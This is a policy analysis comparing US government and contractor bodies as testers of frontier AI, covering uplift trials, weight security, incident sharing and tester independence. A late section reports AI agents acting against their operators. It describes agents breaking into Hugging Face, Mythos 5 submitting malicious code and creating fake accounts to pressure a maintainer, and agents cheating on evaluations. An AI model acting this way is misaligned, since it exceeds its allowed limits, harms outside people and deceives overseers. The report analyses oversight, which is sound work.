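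Incident data is useful only if someone acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* blames the FAA for failing to act on data that showed repeated close encounters near the airport. FedScoop reported that the investigators also found that limited access to such data had made the danger harder for industry and government to see. An AI incident-sharing scheme could also make dangers harder to see if it restricts access too tightly to protect companies' secrets.

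### What would differ for AI companies

In October 2024, MITRE launched a similar scheme for AI, called AI Incident Sharing, which covers attacks on AI systems and accidents involving them (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can submit a report on a public website. MITRE then considers the sender's organisation for a trusted group that receives anonymised reports from others. Reports can cover the affected model and users, the attacker, and how someone noticed the problem. They use a standard format so that companies' security software can read them.

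The scheme depends on people noticing an incident and choosing to report it. Flight recorders capture every flight, so ASIAS analysts can calculate how often something goes wrong. A hundred AI incident reports could come from a thousand conversations or a billion. Analysts could calculate a rate for AI only if companies also shared records of normal use and agreed on what counts as a close call. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes events that could have caused harm but didn't. That is the right approach, but a model's bad intermediate step is harder to define than two aircraft flying too close together.

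Anonymity is also harder to protect with so few companies. Suppose five frontier developers share their number of serious incidents and MITRE publishes only the average, which is 8. A company that had 4 incidents knows that the other four had 36 between them. If it estimates from news reports that three of them had about 5 each, it can work out that the last one had about 21. With 47 airlines, the same calculation would reveal much less. A detailed description of an AI incident could also identify the model.

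Airlines also have a regulator that can punish them, so a promise of non-punitive treatment gives them a reason to report incidents. American AI developers have no equivalent regulator, and worry more about lawsuits, bad publicity and rivals. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes mandatory reporting of certain incidents alongside voluntary reporting. This would stop companies from withholding their worst incidents.

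The ASIAS model has worked outside aviation. With help from MITRE, the government set up a partnership in 2012 in which health insurers and public agencies share data about fraud. AI companies have a common enemy in hackers, as insurers do in fraudsters, so they will probably share information about attacks on their models more readily than evidence that a model deceived its own developer. A pooling scheme could start with attacks, but the people running it should not take a lack of reports about deception as evidence that it isn't happening.

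### FFRDCs as assessors under Executive Order 14409

MITRE and similar centres might also take part in the NSA's secret tests of hacking ability under Executive Order 14409. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo published on 9 October, Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposes that an FFRDC should run the tests instead. The process would have five steps:

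1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department assigns an FFRDC to test it, and the developer gives the centre access directly.
3. The centre runs the tests in an isolated environment and keeps the full logs and code.
4. It sends the department a classified report on its methods and results. For each standard, it reports that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or that the result is undetermined.
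5. The NSA's director makes the final decision.

The "undetermined" verdict is a good idea, because a model near the threshold could score above or below it depending on how the test is set up, as GLM-5.2's two ExploitBench scores suggest. The preserved logs would also let someone else check a disputed result. But the benchmark and the report would still be secret, so developers would be no better able to see how the government had judged them.

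Liu bases the plan on FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors check a company's security and federal officials decide whether to accept the risk. Cloud companies usually pay the FedRAMP assessors who inspect them. Under Liu's plan, the Defense Department would pay the assessors, which would make them more independent of developers.

Liu names four federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) with cybersecurity and AI experience. MITRE's national security centre has the most relevant experience, from its work with OCCULT and CyberLayer. It could test whether a model can attack a network and how likely defenders are to notice.

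Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute would bring long experience in setting security standards and handling software flaws. It runs the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated responses to security problems since 1988, and it helped NIST build the models for TrojAI. Liu cites its work on the Defense Department's security certification for contractors, for which it helped design the assessments and train more than 160,000 people.

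MIT Lincoln Laboratory builds and tests prototypes for the military. In 1998 and 1999 it ran DARPA's evaluations of intrusion-detection software, generating artificial network traffic and hiding attacks in it. That experience would help it build a realistic network with defenders for testing AI systems. The Institute for Defense Analyses runs a centre for communications and computing whose mathematicians work on codes and code-breaking. They could judge whether a model's attack on encryption was new, which few other testers could do.

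### A stake in the sponsor

According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, these centres have no stake in the outcome, because their sponsors fund them and their agreements restrict outside work. This is mostly true with respect to developers, though MITRE's collaboration with Microsoft on ATLAS slightly weakens the claim.

The centres are much less independent of the government. The Defense Department sponsors three of the four, and the NSA sponsors the fourth, at the Institute for Defense Analyses. That fourth centre would be checking models for the director of the NSA, the agency that pays for it. If the NSA wanted a quick clearance for a model it planned to use, or a covered label for one it wanted to see early, the centre's staff would know that the agency could reduce their work later. Liu accepts that FFRDCs are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would still be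 a significant improvement on the present arrangement.

A research centre's work can depend on a single government sponsor, as a funding scare at MITRE showed in 2025. MITRE runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives publicly known software flaws standard numbers. Companies and governments worldwide use these numbers to be sure they mean the same flaw. CISA funds the list. On 15 April 2025 Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, warned the list's board that MITRE's contract would expire the next day. After an outcry from security experts, CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute. Some board members announced a separate foundation so that the list would not depend on one government sponsor.

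This case shows that a sponsor can endanger even a service that much of the world relies on, without ordering any change to its contents. CISA was not punishing an unwelcome finding, since nobody had accused MITRE of publishing anything it disliked. The CVE list had thousands of users who could complain, but almost nobody outside would know if the Defense Department quietly let a classified testing contract lapse.

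Simultaneous reports to another agency would help here, as they would at the NNSA, and so would multi-year funding. The department could also avoid using the NSA's own centre to check the NSA's decisions. MITRE's cybersecurity centre, which NIST sponsors, would in theory be more independent, although MITRE also depends on defence work.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* also proposes a new FFRDC, under the Commerce Department. This would keep the tester separate from the military, but the new centre would have to hire staff and build secure facilities. The centre would also help promote exports, so the Commerce Department would have reasons to want American models to do well.

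### The cost in time and money

Liu concedes that adding an assessor would take time. Within the order's 30 days, the department would have to assign the work, the centre set up and test the model, and the NSA read the report. Liu argues that the delay is manageable because these centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff, and that more credible results justify it.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the memo doesn't estimate how many days the extra steps would take. If assigning the work and arranging access took a week and the NSA needed another week to review the report, only about 16 days would remain for testing. Judging by the Kimi K3 assessment, that could be enough for hacking tests. The department could save time by signing a standing order with each centre and agreeing access terms with developers before they have a model ready.

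Liu estimates that the plan would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. The later figure is two to five times the reported budget of NIST's AI testing centre. Liu rejects that centre as an alternative partly because it has too little money and staff to test models within 30 days. That isn't a strong argument, since Congress could give it the same money. Liu argues more convincingly that the order keeps authority with national security agencies, which would probably rather use centres they already sponsor.

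The plan would need about 38–58 full-time staff, less than 1% of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress allows the department to buy from its FFRDCs. Of these, 20–30 would run 15–30 evaluations a year. If 30 people ran 30 evaluations, each evaluation would get one staff-year of work, or 12 people for a month. That would be enough if developers spread their releases evenly, but if five of them submitted models in the same month, each evaluation would get only six people. The department would then have to borrow staff from other work or let some evaluations run late.

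## RAND: policy analysis and experiments with human participants

RAND, like MITRE, is a non-profit that runs FFRDCs, but its staff mostly write studies for policymakers and do not build systems. It began as an Air Force project after the Second World War, and its FFRDCs include ones that serve the Air Force, the Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. RAND also takes commissions from foreign governments and gifts from private foundations. In AI testing, it is most useful for measuring how much a model helps a person, because that requires an experiment with human participants.

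### The 2024 experiment on planning an attack

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. Both models are long out of date, so the result is now only of historical interest, but the study's design is still worth knowing.

Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, one of them about a doomsday cult. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and model A, and one had the internet and model B. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Nobody did any laboratory work or used classified information.

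Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans for feasibility, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans separately, met for two days to argue about the differences, and then scored them again. The final figure was the geometric mean of the biology and security scores, which penalises a plan that scores very low in either area. A plan with two 3s gets 3.0, while a plan with a 5 and a 1 gets 2.2.

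| Information available | Teams | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 |

Overall, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 64% of the time. None of the plans was a sound basis for a real attack.

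The experiment is decent evidence against a large benefit from the models, but it provides very little evidence about a modest one. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the 12 published scores, runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues say that they could have detected a difference of about one point, but would have needed ten times the sample to detect one of 0.22.

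Who was on a team mattered more than which tools it had. Three extra teams, all with access to a language model, took part outside the main comparison. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of all 15. The third team, whose members were skilled at jailbreaking, ranked first with a score of 5.24. But its members relied mostly on academic papers, and only four experts scored their plan, without the meeting that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

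Model A also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. Mouton and colleagues tested the models only with their safeguards in place.

Other early evidence was similar. OpenAI's test of GPT-4, with 100 participants, found at most a mild and statistically insignificant benefit, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Peppin and colleagues concluded in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but they called the research immature and often speculative. Mouton and colleagues were more careful, writing that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

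### A more worried conclusion from RAND

Less than two years later, RAND published a paper that reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety tests rely too much on the idea of tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that written instructions supposedly can't convey. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They argue that much of what makes such a project succeed can be put into words, which a language model can supply.

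The researchers then questioned three models from 2024 about a difficult laboratory procedure involving a virus. They judged the answers accurate and concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

Brent and McKelvey had no comparison group, and nobody followed the instructions in a laboratory. The bomb-maker is also a weak example, since a single success doesn't show how many people tried and failed. Still, even apart from its newer models, their paper doesn't really contradict the 2024 experiment. Mouton and colleagues asked whether people with a model write better plans than people without one, while Brent and McKelvey asked whether a model can give correct instructions. The two questions have the same answer only if a novice can recognise correct instructions and carry them out.

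### Newer uplift studies

The research group Active Site tested this directly in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off. Los Alamos had tried something similar with ten people.

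Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These results give no sign that AI helped, but again the experiment could easily have missed a benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the experiment had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

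A later, more informative analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

Researchers from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio went back to the transcripts to find out why the models had helped so little (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They looked at a task in which participants had to choose materials from a list, which a model can do because it takes no physical work. Fifty-six participants with AI had requested the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use a combination and a method that could have worked. Because only 12 had finished the task, the original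 analysis had made it seem that the other 44 failed at the bench.

Of the 44 apparent failures of manual skill, 27 had happened before the bench work, often after bad advice from a model. Among the 29 participants who had not already failed, the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41% (12 of 29), instead of 21%. Those 29 may have been more capable than the rest, in which case better advice would have helped the others less than the 41% suggests. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so it would be unwise to use the 2025 result to reassure anyone about current models.

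AI already helps novices a great deal with computer-based biology work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of questions that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants weren't getting the most out of them.

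*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, defined in advance who counted as a non-expert and what counted as a material benefit. Some participants planned with a model from the start, and others wrote a plan without one and revised it with a model the next day. The experts who scored the plans didn't know how each had been written. The researchers confirmed a material benefit only for radiological attacks. Like RAND's 2024 experiment, the study tested planning on paper.

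RAND has also applied the method to hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, commissioned by the British AI Security Institute, in which 157 people attempted three simulated attacks. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, so its main effect may be to help people get started.

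The trial ended in January 2026, and RAND published the results on 28 May. By then the trial's models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were no longer the best available. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues found that the AI available in April 2026 was far more useful to novice hackers.

### What these trials can settle

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how hard laboratory work is. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The Active Site results partly support this. Experts had expected beginners to find growing cells difficult, but it was the easiest of the main tasks, and more than half of the participants without AI managed it. However, very few participants completed the whole sequence, with or without AI, and a real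 attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory.

There is also a dispute about what to compare a model with. Most trials compare it with the internet alone, which is becoming artificial now that search engines give AI answers (Active Site had to block them). The AI developer Reflection instead compared its new model with Kimi K3, which people can already download. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of planning on paper, whose result was not statistically significant. This comparison is fair for measuring what one release adds. But if each new model raised an attacker's chances by 10% over the last, seven releases would nearly double them, and no single trial would raise concern.

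For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a study led by RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials. The interviewees had worked on 16 studies, three of which they never expected to publish because of secrecy. They described models that change during the experiment, comparison groups that use AI anyway, and participants whose skill with AI varies and keeps improving. Standard methods from medicine address some of these problems but work poorly when the manufacturer updates the treatment halfway through. NIST's draft guidance on uplift studies also addresses some of them.

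Large trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. A member of the Active Site team, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), counted four new frontier models launched during the trial. The writer proposes running a large trial about every six months and using it to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model, but acknowledges that this works only if a developer can still tighten the safeguards after release, which rules out open-weight models.

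The trial cost $1.9 million, so two a year would take more than a third of the reported budget of NIST's AI testing centre. According to METR, staffing is a harder problem than funding, since the trial needed four staff working on it for over a year.

### Security levels for model weights

RAND's other main contribution is its work on the theft of model weights. Some tests require a copy of the weights, which makes whoever holds the copy a target. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, written with the head of the security company Irregular, defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop. Irregular's summary of the report, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, counts 38 distinct ways of stealing weights, and the report rates how feasible each is for different attackers.

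| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | The same state hackers' top-priority operations |

A thief can choose which copy of a model's weights to steal. If a developer protects its weights at SL4 and shares them with a university that protects them at SL2, a criminal syndicate that could not steal them from the developer may be able to steal them from the university. Each additional copy also raises the risk. If five holders each had an independent 2% chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 10%.

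An access agreement could therefore require the tester to meet the developer's security level, or it could keep the weights where they are and bring the testers to them. A classified network at a national laboratory might well be safer than the developer's servers. Testers who only send questions to a model don't hold its weights, but they can't examine its internals. Open-weight models don't raise this issue because their weights are already public.

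Companies say little about the level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, with a few starting on SL4. If that is still roughly right, a determined state could steal most leading models, and strict rules for testers would block only one of the ways to steal them. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a group called the SL5 Task Force is now turning the top level into a standard that companies could adopt. Such a standard is overdue, because engineers can't work out what to build from a list of attackers.

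### Crisis games

RAND has run crisis games since the Cold War and has adapted them to advanced AI. In its "Day After" format, players act as senior officials in an emergency. They deal with the crisis, then its aftermath, and then return to the present to discuss what the government should do beforehand.

For AI testing, a game like this lets players rehearse their response to a bad result. Suppose a tester reports that a model already on sale can probably break into hospital networks. The players have to decide who may order it offline, how sure the tester must be, and whom to tell first. If they keep asking for something no test measures, such as how quickly the company could withdraw the model, the testers learn that they should add a test for it.

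A game might also have exposed the flaw in the June 2026 export-control directive, since a player who had run such a service could have predicted that Anthropic would shut out everyone, not just foreign nationals. But games are poor evidence of how likely a crisis is, because someone at RAND wrote the scenario. Players also know that nothing real depends on their choices.

### Where RAND fits

RAND is better suited to designing and interpreting tests than to running them on every new model. The 2024 experiment lasted seven weeks, longer than the 30 days that the executive order on hacking tests allows, and allowed for up to 2,880 hours of participants' time in the 12 main teams. RAND does run some tests without human participants. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tried seven AI agents on specialised biology software and found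 that the agents could manage the first steps. NIST's centre is better equipped to repeat such tests.

Few other bodies are as well placed as RAND to turn test scores into decisions. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) proposes an "if-then" scheme that sets a threshold for each dangerous ability and a response for each threshold. Agreeing on the response before the test makes it harder for a developer or an official to explain away a bad result. The thresholds still need supporting evidence from trials, and most trials so far have been too small to determine whether a model has crossed one.

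RAND may be most useful for reviewing other testers' work. The reanalysis of the Active Site transcripts needed no new participants, and it changed the trial's apparent findings on manual skill. RAND could also reanalyze a developer's unpublished trial if the developer provided the raw records.

### Money from Open Philanthropy and the 2023 executive order

Critics question RAND's independence because Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, funds some of this work. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It is a leading funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI and has links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

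Open Philanthropy's largest gift to RAND was $10.5 million in October 2023, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). The foundation also lists gifts of $5.5 million, $6 million and $2.5 million, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records another $2.5 million. The five gifts total $27 million over about two years. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who used to run IARPA, could decide how to spend all of it.

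The dispute grew when Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report on their most powerful models. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarises the story. A letter to RAND on the Senate Commerce Committee's website says that the order included all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress. It also accuses RAND of close ties to technology companies that stood to benefit. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) reports that Senator Ted Cruz asked Matheny in September 2024 to explain RAND's role and list its federal grants on AI.

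The criticism had already extended to AI testing. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that members of Congress were concerned about NIST's plans to work on AI safety with outside groups, apparently including RAND, and that some RAND staff were uneasy about the Open Philanthropy money.

RAND replied that Matheny had no part in drafting the order and that its researchers gave technical advice because policymakers asked for it. A spokesman said that RAND's job is to research important subjects and share the results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it no longer applies. RAND's answer fairly describes what think tanks do, but it is weaker for an organization that also tests models. If RAND helps decide where a threshold lies and then measures whether a model has crossed it, its staff have some stake in the threshold looking sensible.

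RAND's published findings do not clearly follow its funders' interests. The 2024 experiment came out a few months after the $10.5 million gift and found no significant danger, a result that a funder worried about AI catastrophe would be unlikely to seek. However, Moskovitz's investments could also have given him a financial interest in findings of low risk. He held a stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, until he moved it to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

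RAND could answer much of the criticism by using only government money to test a named company's model. It could also publicly register the design and the threshold before the first participant starts. Active Site publicly registered its main outcome in advance, which was a useful precaution because its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose members made the models in the trial.

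## Which body suits which task, and what none of them covers

RAND can interpret test scores, but it relies on others to produce most of them and to act on them. The other six bodies also have gaps.

| Body | Legal form | Best task | AI testing done | Access to models | Ability to handle secrets | Freedom to publish | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Civilian agency | Standards and unclassified tests | Detailed reports on Chinese models | Voluntary, before release, from five developers | Limited, with help from other agencies | High on paper, but no recent reports devoted to American models | Needs developers' goodwill |
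| NSA | Military intelligence agency | Classified hacking tests | Secret benchmark and threshold | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release to partners | Very high | Almost none | May want to use the models |
| Energy Department laboratories | Mostly contractor-run FFRDCs | Nuclear risk, secure testbeds | Claude red-teaming, small biology trial | By agreement, sometimes on their own machines | Very high, including nuclear secrets | Good for biology, almost none for nuclear results | Large customers of AI companies |
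| DARPA | Military research funder | Inventing tests through prizes | AI Cyber Challenge, GARD | Open models and donated credits | High | Good for methods, poor for military weaknesses | Funds the technology it measures |
| IARPA | Intelligence research funder | Contests scored on hidden data | TrojAI | Open and purpose-built models | High | Good for contest results | Its parent's agencies want to use AI |
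| MITRE | Non-profit that runs FFRDCs | Testing AI in use, pooling incident data | OCCULT, work for agencies | Mostly released models | High | Good for catalogues, otherwise up to the sponsor | Depends on government sponsors |
| RAND | Non-profit that runs FFRDCs | Designing and interpreting human trials | Trials on biology and hacking | Mostly released models | High | Good, unless a client objects | Funders' views, and its own policy advice |

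NIST sets standards and runs tests that need no classified information. The NSA and the Energy Department's weapons specialists test for threats they can't discuss in public. DARPA and IARPA fund new test methods, MITRE checks how AI systems perform in use, and RAND interprets results for policymakers.

### Which bodies could replace each other

DARPA and IARPA are the most interchangeable, since both define a problem, pay rival teams to work on it and have someone else score the results. If cuts at its parent office closed IARPA, DARPA could run a successor to TrojAI, and NIST could again build the test models and score the results. The main loss would be research on the intelligence agencies' own problems, such as whether a model can work out a secret from harmless facts.

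Several bodies could run hacking tests. NIST's centre already does, and MITRE has a simulated network for them. Neither has the NSA's knowledge of the tools foreign hackers already use. That knowledge matters a great deal for setting a threshold but much less for running the test, so the case for having the NSA set the threshold is stronger than the case for having it do both.

RAND, Los Alamos and the private group Active Site have all run uplift studies, so any of them could stand in for another if it had the staff and money.

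Nobody can replace the NNSA's specialists on nuclear weapons, because almost nobody else may lawfully see the correct answers. If the Energy Department stopped working with a developer, as seemed possible with Anthropic in 2026, no other body in the table could take over testing its AI systems on nuclear weapons.

Another body could replace NIST as a tester of open-weight models, since its British counterpart got nearly the same result when it tested GLM-5.2 on hacking. NIST would be much harder to replace as a standards body, since companies accept its standards partly because it is neutral.

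### The three kinds of independence

Testers are least independent of developers when they need developers' cooperation. NIST's centre, the NSA and the national laboratories all rely on developers for access to closed models. NIST's centre also develops methods with companies whose models it tests, as Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes. The national laboratories use developers' products every day. DARPA and IARPA need companies less because they can do much of their work on open models. MITRE has worked with Microsoft on a public catalogue, and RAND has taken gifts from a foundation whose main donor held a stake in Anthropic.

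NIST is the body most independent of the agencies that use AI. The NSA, the weapons laboratories, DARPA and IARPA all belong to organisations that want to use AI, and MITRE and RAND work for such organisations. But NIST also lists among the centre's duties ensuring American "dominance" of international AI standards and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. So the office that publishes test scores for Chinese models is also supposed to help their American competitors. The British results are some reassurance that the scores are fair, but a Chinese developer could reasonably want more.

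The federal agencies are the most exposed to political direction. The administration reportedly told NIST's centre to stop publishing reports on leading models, and the leaders of the NSA, DARPA and IARPA answer to presidential appointees. The contractors that run the national laboratories are less exposed, but the government pays for their work. MITRE and RAND choose their own leaders and each have several clients. A president would find it hard to stop RAND publishing a study that a foundation had paid for, but could easily let a government contract lapse.

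None of the seven is independent in all three ways. RAND comes closest when a neutral funder pays for the study, but it usually can't test a model until it is for sale.

Four of these bodies also depend on the Defense Department. The NSA and DARPA are part of it, and MITRE and RAND run research centres that it sponsors. If all four cleared a model that the department wanted to use, their agreement would be much weaker evidence of safety than four independent opinions.

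### Models that act against their operators' intentions

Most of the testing in the table concerns people who use a model to do harm. A model can also do harm that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents apparently did when they broke into Hugging Face.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) calls this an "SI control incident". In such an incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and those actions compromise limits the operator set to define the task or keep humans in control. The definition excludes cases where an agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in an email, because the attacker directed its actions. The Hugging Face break-in seems to qualify as an SI control incident.

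The document recommends ten voluntary practices, including monitoring agents, shutting down undesired activity and notifying the government. These should help a developer that has an incident, but they don't measure how likely a particular model is to cause one. The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center helped write them, so some of the agency's staff are working on more than models' hacking ability.

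Of the seven, NIST's centre comes closest to testing for this danger. Its research blog has covered agents that cheat on evaluations, a mild form of the same problem because the agent gets its score in a way the tester didn't intend. But NIST says the centre should concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and the centre's stated duties mention covert malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems. Still, "such as" allows for other risks, and the incidents of summer 2026 make the risk from American models fairly demonstrable too.

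DARPA and IARPA have funded related research. DARPA's planned market of trading agents would let testers look for deception, and IARPA's contest included an attempt to produce an agent that misbehaves once nobody can stop it. Both projects are meant to develop methods, and neither agency regularly tests frontier models for such behaviour.

One foreign government body, Britain's AISI, directly studies alignment, which is whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. During hacking tests that AISI ran in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) then investigated how far a failure of alignment was the cause. The institute was partly investigating itself, since its own test environment had let the model reach real people, but it published an incident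 report, and Anthropic carried out a separate analysis.

American private evaluators also work on alignment, but on terms that the developer sets. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, assesses Anthropic's own account of misalignment risk. The review relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions, but readers of a review done under such terms can't know how many others a company has blocked. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future.

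A public body would have an advantage here if Congress paid for the work, but it would still have trouble catching rare failures. If an agent seriously exceeds its instructions once in every 2,000 long tasks, a tester who runs 200 tasks will probably miss it. A developer whose customers run a million tasks should expect about 500 cases, though they will be found only if someone looks for them.

### Monitoring, publication and the power to act

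Developers hold the records that would reveal those cases. None of the seven bodies has regular access to them, so companies are largely responsible for monitoring their own systems after release. NIST has published a review of current practices and difficulties in this monitoring. It also held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's summary, the workshop report calls for work on collecting evidence and on how responsibility is divided among developers, the organisations that deploy their models, and users. MITRE also collects incident reports, but relies on people to submit them voluntarily.

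Someone who helped set up NIST's AI safety work in 2023 thinks outside testing also starts too late. In Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, this former insider compares it to testing a computer chip only at the end of the production line, which can show that the chip failed but not which step went wrong. On this view, NIST should have placed evaluation teams inside and alongside the leading companies. Such teams would probably find problems sooner, but they would work every day with the people they were judging, and a company that disliked their findings could ask them to leave unless a law or contract protected them.

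None of the bodies in the table regularly publishes what outside testers found in new American models. Only NIST's centre has regularly published scores for new models, and its recent reports include American models only for comparison.

None of the seven bodies can order a developer to delay a release or fix a fault. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects voluntary information-sharing to become less adequate as companies have more to lose from being open. That is plausible, because a bad result would hurt a company most just before it launches an expensive model. A law could give a tester more power, but the history of the Pentagon's weapons testers suggests that a law alone may not be enough.

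### How the Pentagon's weapons testers lost staff and public reports

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after American soldiers in Vietnam had carried M16 rifles that jammed and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had done badly in tests. The office was meant to be independent of the people who develop and buy weapons, and its director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. According to POGO, a watchdog group, the law requires the office to test whether major weapons are ready for combat before mass production, and to send Congress an unclassified report every year. The office therefore had a fixed place in the decision to mass-produce a weapon and a duty to publish, both of which AI testers lack.

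In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He called some of its work redundant and said that it slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Developers make a similar complaint about AI reviews, and it is sometimes justified. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

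Two Democrats in Congress who oppose the cuts quote the auditors' figures in a letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173, so the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly six. POGO counts a similar drop in programmes, from 251 to 152.

The order also ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the test data. Staff lost access to the central collection for about two months. GAO has since asked whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data. An AI testing body that leaves its transcripts and scores with a contractor could lose access to them in the same way.

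On 30 July 2026 the office then removed the links to its public annual reports going back 25 years. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official's explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. This concern has some merit, since AI is good at combining scattered facts. But the reports were unclassified, adversaries had years to copy them, and on 17 August POGO found the unlinked files still on the same website. POGO argues that the removal appears to break the law.

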